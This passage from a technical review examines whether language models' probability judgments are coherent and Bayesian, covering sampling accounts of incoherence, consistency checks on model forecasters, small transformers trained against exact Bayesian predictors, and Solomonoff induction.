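mean = Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)²

With N = 8 and β = 1, the mean is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every judgment towards one half. The table shows the result for a set of coherent underlying probabilities.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
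|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Rainy and not cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If A is rainy and B is cold, all three sums are zero for the underlying probabilities. For the average judgments they are 0, 0.10 and 0.20, because each term includes the same constant, 0.1, which cancels between added and subtracted terms but remains for each unpaired term. With 98 samples the constant would shrink to 0.01, so the account can treat a larger model as one that draws more samples. A judge with no samples would answer 0.5 to every question, and the sums would be 0, 0.5 and 1.

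The variance formula also reproduces the inverted U. In this example the standard deviation is 14 percentage points when θ is 0.5 and 8 points when it is 0.1. But this is weak support for the Bayesian Sampler, because answers between 0 and 1 cannot vary much if their average is close to either end, so nearly any source of randomness would produce a similar curve.

The sums also do not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival account, in which people take samples without a prior but sometimes misread them. If they misread each sample with probability d, their average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d. With d = 0.1 this is again 0.8θ + 0.1, so the two accounts predict the same three sums.

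Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the two accounts. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because de Finetti's theorem lets them write next-token prediction as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which they take to be the event's probability. The derivation treats the words of the prompt as exchangeable, assumes that the model truthfully reports the hidden probability, and replaces the most probable answer with the average one. They concede that tokens may not be exchangeable. It is also unclear what the samples would be, since a question about Greece leaving the EU contains no observations of that event.

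*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) disputes the more general assumption that language models decide by sampling. Other researchers had inferred models' priors with simulated Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one quantity given another. The paper shows that this procedure can converge to a "false prior" when the underlying system is deterministic. Human-like output is therefore not enough to show that a model samples the way people are thought to.

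### The profit from betting against a forecaster

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation seem a milder error than 0.89 and 0.01, but both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so a measure based only on that difference treats them alike. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit someone could make by betting against the stated probabilities.

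Suppose a market maker sells bets on events, uses a model's probabilities as the prices, and lets anyone move them. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. One of these amounts is always negative, so moving a single price carries a risk. But if the prices of related events contradict each other, a trader can move them together and profit whatever happens. The measure of inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

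If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the trader's best move is to lower the two prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1.

- If the event happens, the trader loses log(0.5/0.449) = 0.106 on the first price and gains log(0.449/0.4) = 0.117 on the second.
- If it does not happen, the trader gains log(0.551/0.5) = 0.096 on the first and loses log(0.6/0.551) = 0.086 on the second.

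The profit is 0.010 either way. For a probability f of the event and g of its negation, the general formula is

profit = −2 log( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) )

which is zero only when f + g = 1. For 0.89 and 0.01 the guaranteed profit is 0.057, nearly six times as much. Paleka and colleagues counted a forecaster as failing a check when the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01.

They applied this measure to ten kinds of check. One requires paraphrases to get the same probability, and another requires P(A) · P(B | A) to equal P(A and B). A third, the expected-evidence check, requires the forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts for A given B and A given not B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not B. The researchers took forecasting questions from prediction sites and generated others from news articles. All had resolved by September 2024, after the training data of every tested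 model ended. A language model then combined them into related questions, which the forecasters answered separately.

The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's first reasoning models. One of the reasoning models, o1-mini, failed 58% of the negation checks built from prediction-site questions and 52% of those built from news.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The average guaranteed profit over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the prediction-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure, based on how far the forecasts depart from what random error would produce, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

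Individual checks varied widely in how well they correlated with the Brier score. The check on conditional probability and a longer version of it with three events had the strongest correlations, between 0.71 and 0.92 on the two sets of questions, while negation had 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. These correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. Error rates on the MMLU knowledge benchmark also correlated with the Brier score, though less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38.

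### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency causes errors, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini a question along with logically related ones, then answers with the price the trader would set. They applied the method to its own output for up to four rounds. For expected evidence, each round added a new related question. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds, with inconsistency measured as guaranteed profit.

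| Check enforced | Inconsistency on that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The method made forecasts more consistent on the checks it enforced, but enforcing the negation check made them less accurate and, on average over the ten checks, less consistent. Enforcing the paraphrase or expected evidence check made forecasts slightly more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method did not reliably improve accuracy.

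Averaging over paraphrases probably helps because it cancels some of the random variation between wordings. Including the negated question may make the forecast worse if the model answers that question less well, because the method then mixes a worse forecast into a better one. The researchers did not test either explanation, and they used only one small model. Still, the results weaken the idea that inconsistency causes inaccuracy. The correlation across models is easier to explain if stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

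### The total-probability test on models of 2026

The expected-evidence check is an instance of the law of total probability, which says that the probability of X is the average of its probabilities under each possible state z of some hidden fact, weighted by how likely the states are:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an October preprint, tests seven current models on this law. The motivation is a proposal by the research organisation LawZero to build a non-agentic AI that predicts by Bayesian reasoning over hidden explanations. Such a system could answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations, and the two answers should agree. Potash asks whether ordinary models already meet this standard.

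In one type of question, the model reads that several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others are careless, and each has a record of past reports. The model is not told whether one particular newspaper is careful. Potash asks in five separate calls for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the newspaper is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case, so the model cannot see its other answers. The correct probability of closure can be computed, and in one example it is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

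Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds and calls it the residual. Suppose that a model gives a 0.6 probability that a source is careful and 0.4 that it is careless, and gives the event a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Its own answers imply

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, the residual is log(0.70/0.30) − log(0.62/0.38) = 0.85 − 0.49 = 0.36. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the average. The log-odds scale gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points can change the odds a lot.

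A single residual does not show whether a model has inconsistent beliefs or whether its answers merely fluctuate. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 for the three wordings would suggest fluctuation around a consistent belief, while 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would suggest a real inconsistency that rewording does not remove. Let r̄ be a question's average residual over the three wordings and σ² the variance between wordings. Even a consistent model would rarely have an r̄ of exactly zero, because three fluctuating numbers seldom cancel completely, and the expected square of what remains is σ²/3. Potash therefore estimates the persistent inconsistency as

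√(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

and sets it to zero if the difference is negative. The table gives the main results in log-odds. The first column uses one wording of all 90 questions about a hidden fact, and the next two use the smaller set of reworded questions.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent inconsistency | Rewording noise (σ) | Error against the right answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
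|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

On the probability scale, the average gap is 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM have the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly fluctuate with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's persist, so averaging would help less. The persistent part is clearly different from zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though small for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates come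 from only 57 questions and have wide margins of error. For example, the estimate for Opus is 0.00, but its interval reaches 0.14.

The average residual fell to 0.055 or less for every model on invented questions that stated every number, so the models can do the arithmetic. Potash also built questions from claims that combine several facts, such as that a company is American and publishes a certain author, and replaced the real names with invented ones. Even when these questions gave every probability, the average residual was 0.38 for Haiku and 0.19 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the questions used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, Haiku's residual rose to 0.80 and Gemini's to 0.64.

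The test also included questions about interventions, one of which described batteries from two production lines and asked what fraction would keep their capacity if technicians charged them slowly, whichever line they came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. That rate is misleading because technicians had not chosen those batteries at random. DeepSeek answered all the component questions correctly, and those answers implied the right figure, 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Apart from these two errors, nearly every model's direct answers matched its own calculation on this type of question.

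Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and DeepSeek, which wrote over 30 times as many reasoning tokens as either, came third. These models differ in many ways, but Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model, and answers were no more consistent with the wording that led to more reasoning. Larger differences in the amount of reasoning could still matter, since all the models used at least some.

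Larger residuals went with less accurate answers. Within each model, the correlation between residual size and error was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large where the residual exceeded 0.5 as where it was below 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. If the residual is 1, the direct answer or the calculated one must be off by at least 0.5.

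We cannot tell from the residual whether the direct or the calculated answer is wrong. On the questions where each model was most inconsistent, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all questions, it was closer than the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing a model's direct answers with its calculated ones would therefore make it consistent without making it more accurate in general, much as enforcing negation did for GPT-4o-mini.

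### Human text, sampling noise or something else

If models get their incoherence from human text, they should make the same errors as people, and larger models should reproduce those errors more faithfully, as happened with common misconceptions in older models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models made the same errors as people, but that larger models deviated less. This may be because models are trained to give correct answers after they learn to predict text, which pushes them away from imitation. Testing models without that later training would be more informative.

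Newer models also commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgments, against 58.5% for people. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models violated the rule on 0% to 10% of English test items, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0%. But the same models broke a less famous rule, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases, in 28% to 33% of cases. A model could avoid the conjunction fallacy because its training data contains many discussions of it, without being coherent in general.

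The Bayesian Sampler attributes incoherence to inference from few samples, and it makes a testable prediction about sets of three mutually exclusive labels. Li, He and Li used such sets in their experiments. In one task, for example, one statement could imply another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked for the probability that the label was X, that it was not X, and that it was one of the other two. Since exactly one label applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 across the three labels for the first question and 2/3 for the others.

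They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the number it stated and from the probability of "yes" as its first token. The table shows how far the averages were from the coherent values. The first row shows the Bayesian Sampler's predictions with five samples and β = 1, parameter values that fit Jev's answers to the first question.

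| Source of the probabilities | "Is X" | "Is not X" | "Is Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Sampler | +0.048 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | +0.009 | +0.046 | Not asked |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |

A pull towards one half is consistent with Jev's answers to two of the three questions. Its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average, and people also tend to give more than 1 in total to three or more exclusive possibilities. But the pull cannot explain why Jev treats "is not X" and "is Y or Z" differently, although they mean the same thing. It does not fit Qwen under either method of obtaining probabilities. For a statement and its negation, Qwen's stated probabilities add up to more than 1 on average, and its first-token probabilities to less than 1.

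Qwen's stated probabilities were also coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. Such answers usually satisfy the negation check exactly, but when they fail, the errors are large, as when a model gives 0.95 to both a statement and its negation. People also prefer round numbers, so an ideal predictor of human answers might show some of this coarseness.

Sampling noise explains part of Potash's results. The answers of all seven models changed with the wording, and this variation accounted for most of GLM's inconsistency. But noise cannot explain inconsistency that persists across wordings, and the Bayesian Sampler's pull towards one half produces little of it. With eight samples and β = 1, the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 would give an average direct answer of 0.596 and an average calculated answer of 0.585. The residual is only 0.05 because the pull affects both answers.

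Averaging several estimates should reduce errors that come from sampling noise, but how one obtains the estimates matters. In one of Jhang's experiments, models gave several probability estimates in a single reply. Asking them to also weight each estimate raised their average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone. This is not strong evidence against sampling noise as a source of error, because estimates in the same reply depend on one another.

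The persistent errors Potash found are hard to attribute to a cause that all models share. For six of the seven models, most of the persistent inconsistency was specific to individual questions, with little tendency to answer too high or too low across questions. The tendencies that did exist went in opposite directions. On the questions about combined claims that used only verbal descriptions, DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 higher than its calculated ones, and Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower. People often overestimate conjunctions, which is consistent with DeepSeek's direction but the reverse of Gemini's. DeepSeek was also almost exactly consistent on most questions and far off on a few, which looks more like isolated mistakes than a general rule for judging probability.

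Potash infers that the failures come from each model's training. That is plausible, since developers train their models on broadly similar human text, and an ideal predictor of that text would not lean in opposite directions at different companies. But the seven models also differ in size, architecture and reasoning effort, so the comparison cannot show that training is the cause.

### Coherent and still wrong

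A model's probabilities can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, without being accurate about the world. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who believes that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. These probabilities add up to 1, but the correct value for each is 0.5.

A forecaster can also be coherent while giving uninformative answers. In the experiment with three labels, answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its complement satisfies all the checks, as Li, He and Li point out. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. It would fail the conditional probability check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and their formula for that check gives a guaranteed profit of 0.07. The conditional check may have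 tracked accuracy so well partly because a forecaster cannot pass it by answering 50% to everything.

Mathematicians have proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the events turn out. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does not. The improvement here is tiny, and other coherent forecasts can be less accurate than the original. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are also coherent, but their total squared error would be 1.62 if the event did not happen.

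Potash's results also show a gap between coherence and accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own calculations by 0.08 log-odds on average, but from the right answers by 0.34. Many questions described probabilities only in words, and the right answers came from hidden numbers behind those words. A model that interprets "usually" as 70% when the hidden number is 85% can be fully coherent and still wrong. An ideal predictor would also have to guess what the writer meant.

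## Small transformers tested against an exact Bayesian answer

Potash chose the numbers that the questions came from and could therefore measure a model's errors. For ordinary text, nobody can compute the ideal prediction. A pretrained model may also predict well because it was trained on similar text, so good predictions are weak evidence of Bayesian updating.

To avoid both problems, researchers train small transformers from scratch on data they generate themselves. These models use the same architecture and log-loss objective as large language models, but their training sequences all come from a known process that can generate unlimited data. If a transformer still departs from the ideal predictor, inconsistent human writing can't be the cause.

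### A code with a computable answer

Suppose a code replaces each of the letters A to E with one of the same five letters and never uses a letter twice. There are 5! = 120 such codes, all equally likely. A sequence shows that A becomes C and B becomes D, and the task is to predict what C becomes. Six codes fit both pairs. Two of them turn C into A, two into B and two into E, so the ideal prediction is 1/3 for each of these letters and zero for C and D, which the code has already used.

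The entropy of a prediction measures its remaining uncertainty. It is the average log loss the prediction would have if its probabilities were right. Here the entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. It starts at 2.32 bits, falls to 2 bits after one pair, and reaches zero after four.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used codes on 20 symbols, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Every training sequence had a new random code, so 150,000 training steps with 64 sequences each covered about one code in 250 billion, and memorising codes would not help with a new sequence. The calculation is easy, however, because a predictor only has to spread its probability evenly over the unused symbols.

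A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million parameters learned to do this. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of its predictions differed from the ideal value by 0.003 bits on average. Different predictions can have the same entropy, and in the example, giving 1/3 to each of B, C and D would also result in 1.58 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions as well, and found a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats for symbols that had not yet appeared as inputs.

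### Tracking a hidden state

The second task involves a source that changes as it produces the sequence. For a simple version, take the two coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time, and suppose that someone may secretly swap them between tosses, with probability 10%. After one head, the weight on the 80% coin is 0.80. Allowing for a swap lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a second head raises it to

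0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92

Without swaps it would be 0.94. Order matters in this task, and the exact Bayesian calculation discounts older tosses.

The experiment used five hidden states and five visible symbols. Each sequence began with a header that gave new random probabilities for moving between states and for producing symbols, so the model had to infer the state but not these probabilities. A transformer with nine layers and 2.68 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits over the 20 observations in a sequence.

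That figure needs some caution. When Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures on the same task, they reported an error about 650 times as large, 0.049 bits, for a transformer of nearly the same size. They attribute the difference to using a separate model, matched in size to the other networks. Their two measures of distance between the full distributions also conflict, because the KL divergence they report is too small to be consistent with their total variation distance of 0.018. Even 0.049 bits is only 2% of the largest possible entropy for five symbols. The transformer was close to the Bayesian answer, but "exact", the word Agarwal and colleagues use, is too strong.

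### Networks without attention

To find out whether attention is responsible, Agarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Mamba does the same, but the current input has more control over what the memory keeps. The third, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), receives the whole prompt at once and has neither memory nor attention. They also tested recall with a task in which the prompt listed 16 pairs of symbols and the model had to supply the partner of a given symbol.

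| Network | Codes, entropy error (bits) | Hidden state, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Attention is not necessary for Bayesian updating. Mamba and the LSTM were almost as accurate as the transformer on the codes, and Mamba was more accurate on the hidden state. The transformer was better at recall, where attention can look up any earlier token directly. Mamba came close on recall but needed 2.5 times as many passes through the training data.

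The failures of the other networks are weaker evidence about what those networks can represent. A network that ignored the prompt and always gave each of the 20 symbols a probability of 1/20 would have an average error of 1.1 bits on the codes as the paper describes them. The MLP did worse, so its training probably went wrong. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions to what each network learned under their training procedure.

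### How the layers might narrow the possibilities

In an attention layer, each position produces a query, which is compared with the keys of the tokens so far. The closeness of each match determines how much information the position takes from that token. Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the transformer that learned the codes. In the first layer, the keys of different symbols point in nearly perpendicular directions, which lets later layers address each symbol separately. In the middle layers, queries match fewer and fewer keys, which the researchers interpret as ruling out hypotheses. In the last layers, the retrieved information varies more finely with how much uncertainty remains. This change happens late in training, when attention has mostly settled, and it improves predictions most near the end of a sequence, where few symbols are left.

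The evidence supports parts of this account. Removing one particular attention head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other, and removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold. These results show that the model uses every layer, but not that each layer eliminates hypotheses. Attention can select only tokens in the prompt, while the possible answers are the symbols that have not yet appeared as outputs. The narrowing attention could equally be collecting the used symbols for a later step to exclude.

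### Choosing between kinds of rule

A reader of real text must also work out what kind of source it comes from. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) added this problem. For each sequence, a class of codes is drawn at random, then a code from that class. In one experiment, the code was equally likely to be a shift, which moves every symbol the same number of places around a circle, or to be drawn at random from all codes.

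In the five-letter example, the pairs A to C and B to D fit a shift of two places. There are 5 shifts, so a random shift produces these pairs with probability 1/5, while a random code produces them with probability 1/20. The odds of a shift are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A shift would turn C into E, so the ideal prediction for E is 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87, compared with 1/3 under a random code. With 16 symbols, two pairs that fit the same shift make a shift 94% probable.

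The researchers trained transformers with 2.8 million parameters on several such problems. The symbols had a fixed meaning for some models and were relabelled at random in every sequence for others. In the relabelled sequences for shifts, a header gave the current order of the labels. The table shows the average entropy error in bits.

| Classes to tell apart | Fixed symbols | Relabelled symbols |
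|---|---|---|
| Shifts or any code | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant or any code | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapped pairs or any code | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swapped pairs or cycles of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Multiplication plus a shift or any code | 1.11 | – |

In a code of swapped pairs, if 3 becomes 9, then 9 becomes 3. Recognising such a code requires only matching symbols, and the models did it almost perfectly under either labelling. They could also distinguish swapped pairs from cycles of three. Neither class contains the other, so the models could not have done this by always preferring the narrower class until the evidence contradicted it.

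When the labels changed between sequences, the models learned to rule out symbols already used but never learned the arithmetic needed to recognise a shift. Increasing the size to 316 million parameters lowered the error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps did not help. A model whose labels stayed the same in every sequence reached 0.009 bits, so arbitrary labels alone did not cause the failure. A model trained only to decode the header did so perfectly, but one that had to decode it and then add a constant was right just 18.6% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. The models seem to have difficulty applying arithmetic learned in their weights to symbols whose meaning appears only in context.

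These failures cannot come from flawed data, since the sequences contained everything the ideal predictor needs, but they may come from limited training. Even with fixed symbols, one model trained for 80,000 steps before it suddenly learned to recognise shifts. Dalal and colleagues found that starting with mostly shifts sped this up about fivefold, but they did not try this method or longer training on multiplication plus a shift. A model with 25 million parameters also failed on that problem, so size is an unlikely explanation. A better training procedure might still succeed.

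### Outside the training conditions

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer to track a hidden state over 20 observations. Its error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits with 30 observations and 0.029 bits with 50. The researchers emphasise that the error grows smoothly past the twentieth observation, which suggests that the model did not memorise a separate procedure for each position. The rule it learned was still only an approximation, because the exact rule would work for a sequence of any length. A version trained without attention in its top two layers also had a small error at 20 observations, but its error at 50 was 1.79 bits.

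*Universal priors* (2026) examines how transformers estimate many unknown quantities from noisy data. It reports that a transformer comes very close to the exact Bayesian estimate under its training conditions, but proposes that on longer inputs the model updates with the likelihood raised to some power, so that the evidence counts for too much or too little. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), however, summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to the Bayesian answer on data unlike their training data.

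A model that does badly outside its training conditions may still be predicting as an ideal Bayesian would, because the ideal predictor also does badly if its prior excludes the true source. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers fail in the same way. In their main task, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of items, and each item depends only on the previous item of its own kind. The transformers trained with a fixed table linking tokens to pairs, which the researchers then shuffled without any signal to the model. A Bayesian predictor that assumes the old table should keep losing about 2.24 bits per token more than one that knows the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's measured excess loss was 2.30 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.31.

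Feder and Urbanke also tested a version in which the table changed with every sequence, so the model had to work out which tokens were paired. Two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. Size and training changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The small remaining gap fits the results on relabelled codes, because finding the pairs requires no arithmetic on the labels. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap to the Bayesian prediction also generally shrank as the number of training prompts grew.

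All these experiments draw a new source for every training sequence, and the results change when the same sources recur. Suppose researchers choose 32 coin biases at random and generate every training sequence with one of those 32 coins. The ideal predictor for this corpus would learn the 32 biases and consider no others. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* reproduces an earlier finding that, as the number of recurring sources grows, transformers instead start to predict as if any source of the same type, such as a coin with any bias, were possible. With an intermediate number of sources, a transformer first predicts in this general way and later moves towards the recurring sources, so its apparent prior depends on when training stops. The general prior may well be more useful for new sources, but it does not minimise log loss on the training distribution.

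The same work shows that a model can match the Bayesian predictions without matching the Bayesian posterior, because two priors can give the same average prediction but different posteriors. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin equally likely to always land heads or always land tails both give heads a probability of one half on the first toss. The researchers therefore had the models generate long continuations and estimated the source from each one. With few recurring sources, the recovered posteriors matched the Bayesian ones on familiar prompts. In a regression task, however, the recovered posteriors for unfamiliar prompts matched neither the recurring sources nor the general type. The researchers could not tell whether this mismatch came from the model or from their method of recovering the posterior.

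### From small transformers to large language models

The successful experiments show that a transformer can represent near-exact Bayesian updating in context, and that ordinary training can produce it when the training data require it. This rules out one possible explanation for the failures of large models, that the architecture makes coherent updating impossible. It does not show that pretraining on human text teaches the same skill, because human text mixes many kinds of source, repeats some of them many times, and seldom presents a clean sequence of independent evidence. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with the Bayesian answer to break down when the data are not fresh draws from a stable class, and the order effects in Qwen2.5 show that large models can fall short even on coin tosses.

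Dalal and colleagues tested five pretrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the swapped-pairs task. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, about 55 times a typical good score for the small transformer. They call the comparison directional because they had to estimate the models' probabilities from the top five tokens or from 20 samples.

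Another problem with the comparison is that the prompt told the pretrained models the function was one-to-one, but not that half of all the functions were swapped pairs. An ideal predictor of human text might have given swapped pairs a prior of 1%. In one of the paper's examples, the first three observations favour swapped pairs by 17 to 1, which raises a 50% prior to 95% but a 1% prior only to 15%. Some of the measured error may therefore come from a reasonable difference in priors.

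None of these experiments tests how a model learns facts in its weights. Each sequence in the code tasks has a new code, unrelated to the others, which rules out memorisation but also leaves the model no facts to store. The contrast with the reversal curse is clearest for swapped pairs. After reading that 3 becomes 9, the small transformer predicts that 9 becomes 3 with about the confidence the evidence warrants. The left-to-right transformers of Kitouni and colleagues, which had to store fixed pairs in their weights, could not reverse them.

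## What the failures imply for the claim that language models approximate universal induction

Small transformers can come close to an ideal Bayesian predictor when researchers choose the sources of the data. Some researchers make the much broader claim that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian predictor proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964 that considers every source a computer could simulate. The failures of reversal, order and stated probability bear on different parts of that claim.

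### Solomonoff induction

Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and watching what it prints. The probability that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A particular 10-bit program turns up by chance once in 1,024 tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs dominate the sum. The prediction for the next symbol a is M(xa) / M(x). This is Bayesian updating in which each program starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) and drops out when its output disagrees with the data.

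Nobody can run every program, but the calculation is easy for a limited class. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) defines 177,591 programs that print sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A program that repeats a pair of symbols takes 6.17 bits, and one that chooses each symbol from the previous two takes 20.43 bits. After the sequence 0 1 0 1, the remaining programs have these weights.

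| What the program does | Programs left | Total weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a pair | 1 | 64.7% | 0 |
| Chooses each symbol from the one before | 3 | 21.6% | 0 |
| Chooses each symbol from the two before | 2,187 | 7.2% | 0 |
| Repeats a block of four | 1 | 3.6% | 0 |
| Repeats a block of five | 3 | 2.9% | 0, 1 or 2 |

The mixture gives 0 a probability of 98%. The single shortest program has nine times the weight of the 2,187 long ones together.

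Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee. Let μ be the true source, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. Then the total squared error, summed over all future predictions and averaged over the sequences that μ produces, satisfies

Σₜ E Σₐ (M(a | x₍<t₎) − μ(a | x₍<t₎))² ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The bound follows from the weight of the true source, as it does for a mixture of two coins. M gives μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so its total extra log loss is at most about K(μ) bits, and its total squared error is at most ln 2 times that. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 693. A predictor that always gave 0 and 1 equal probability would exceed that after 1,386 bits of a deterministic sequence.

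The guarantee covers only predictions. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) applies it to a learner who only hears examples of a language. The learner's predictions come to respect the language's restrictions, but the learner is not guaranteed to recover the grammar that produced the examples.

M is not an ordinary probability distribution. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 fixes this, but M is also uncomputable. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves this with an argument based on one by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor has a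 log loss of at least one bit at every step. Such a sequence exists for every language model, so a language model can at best approximate the ideal predictor.

### Arguments that language models approximate it

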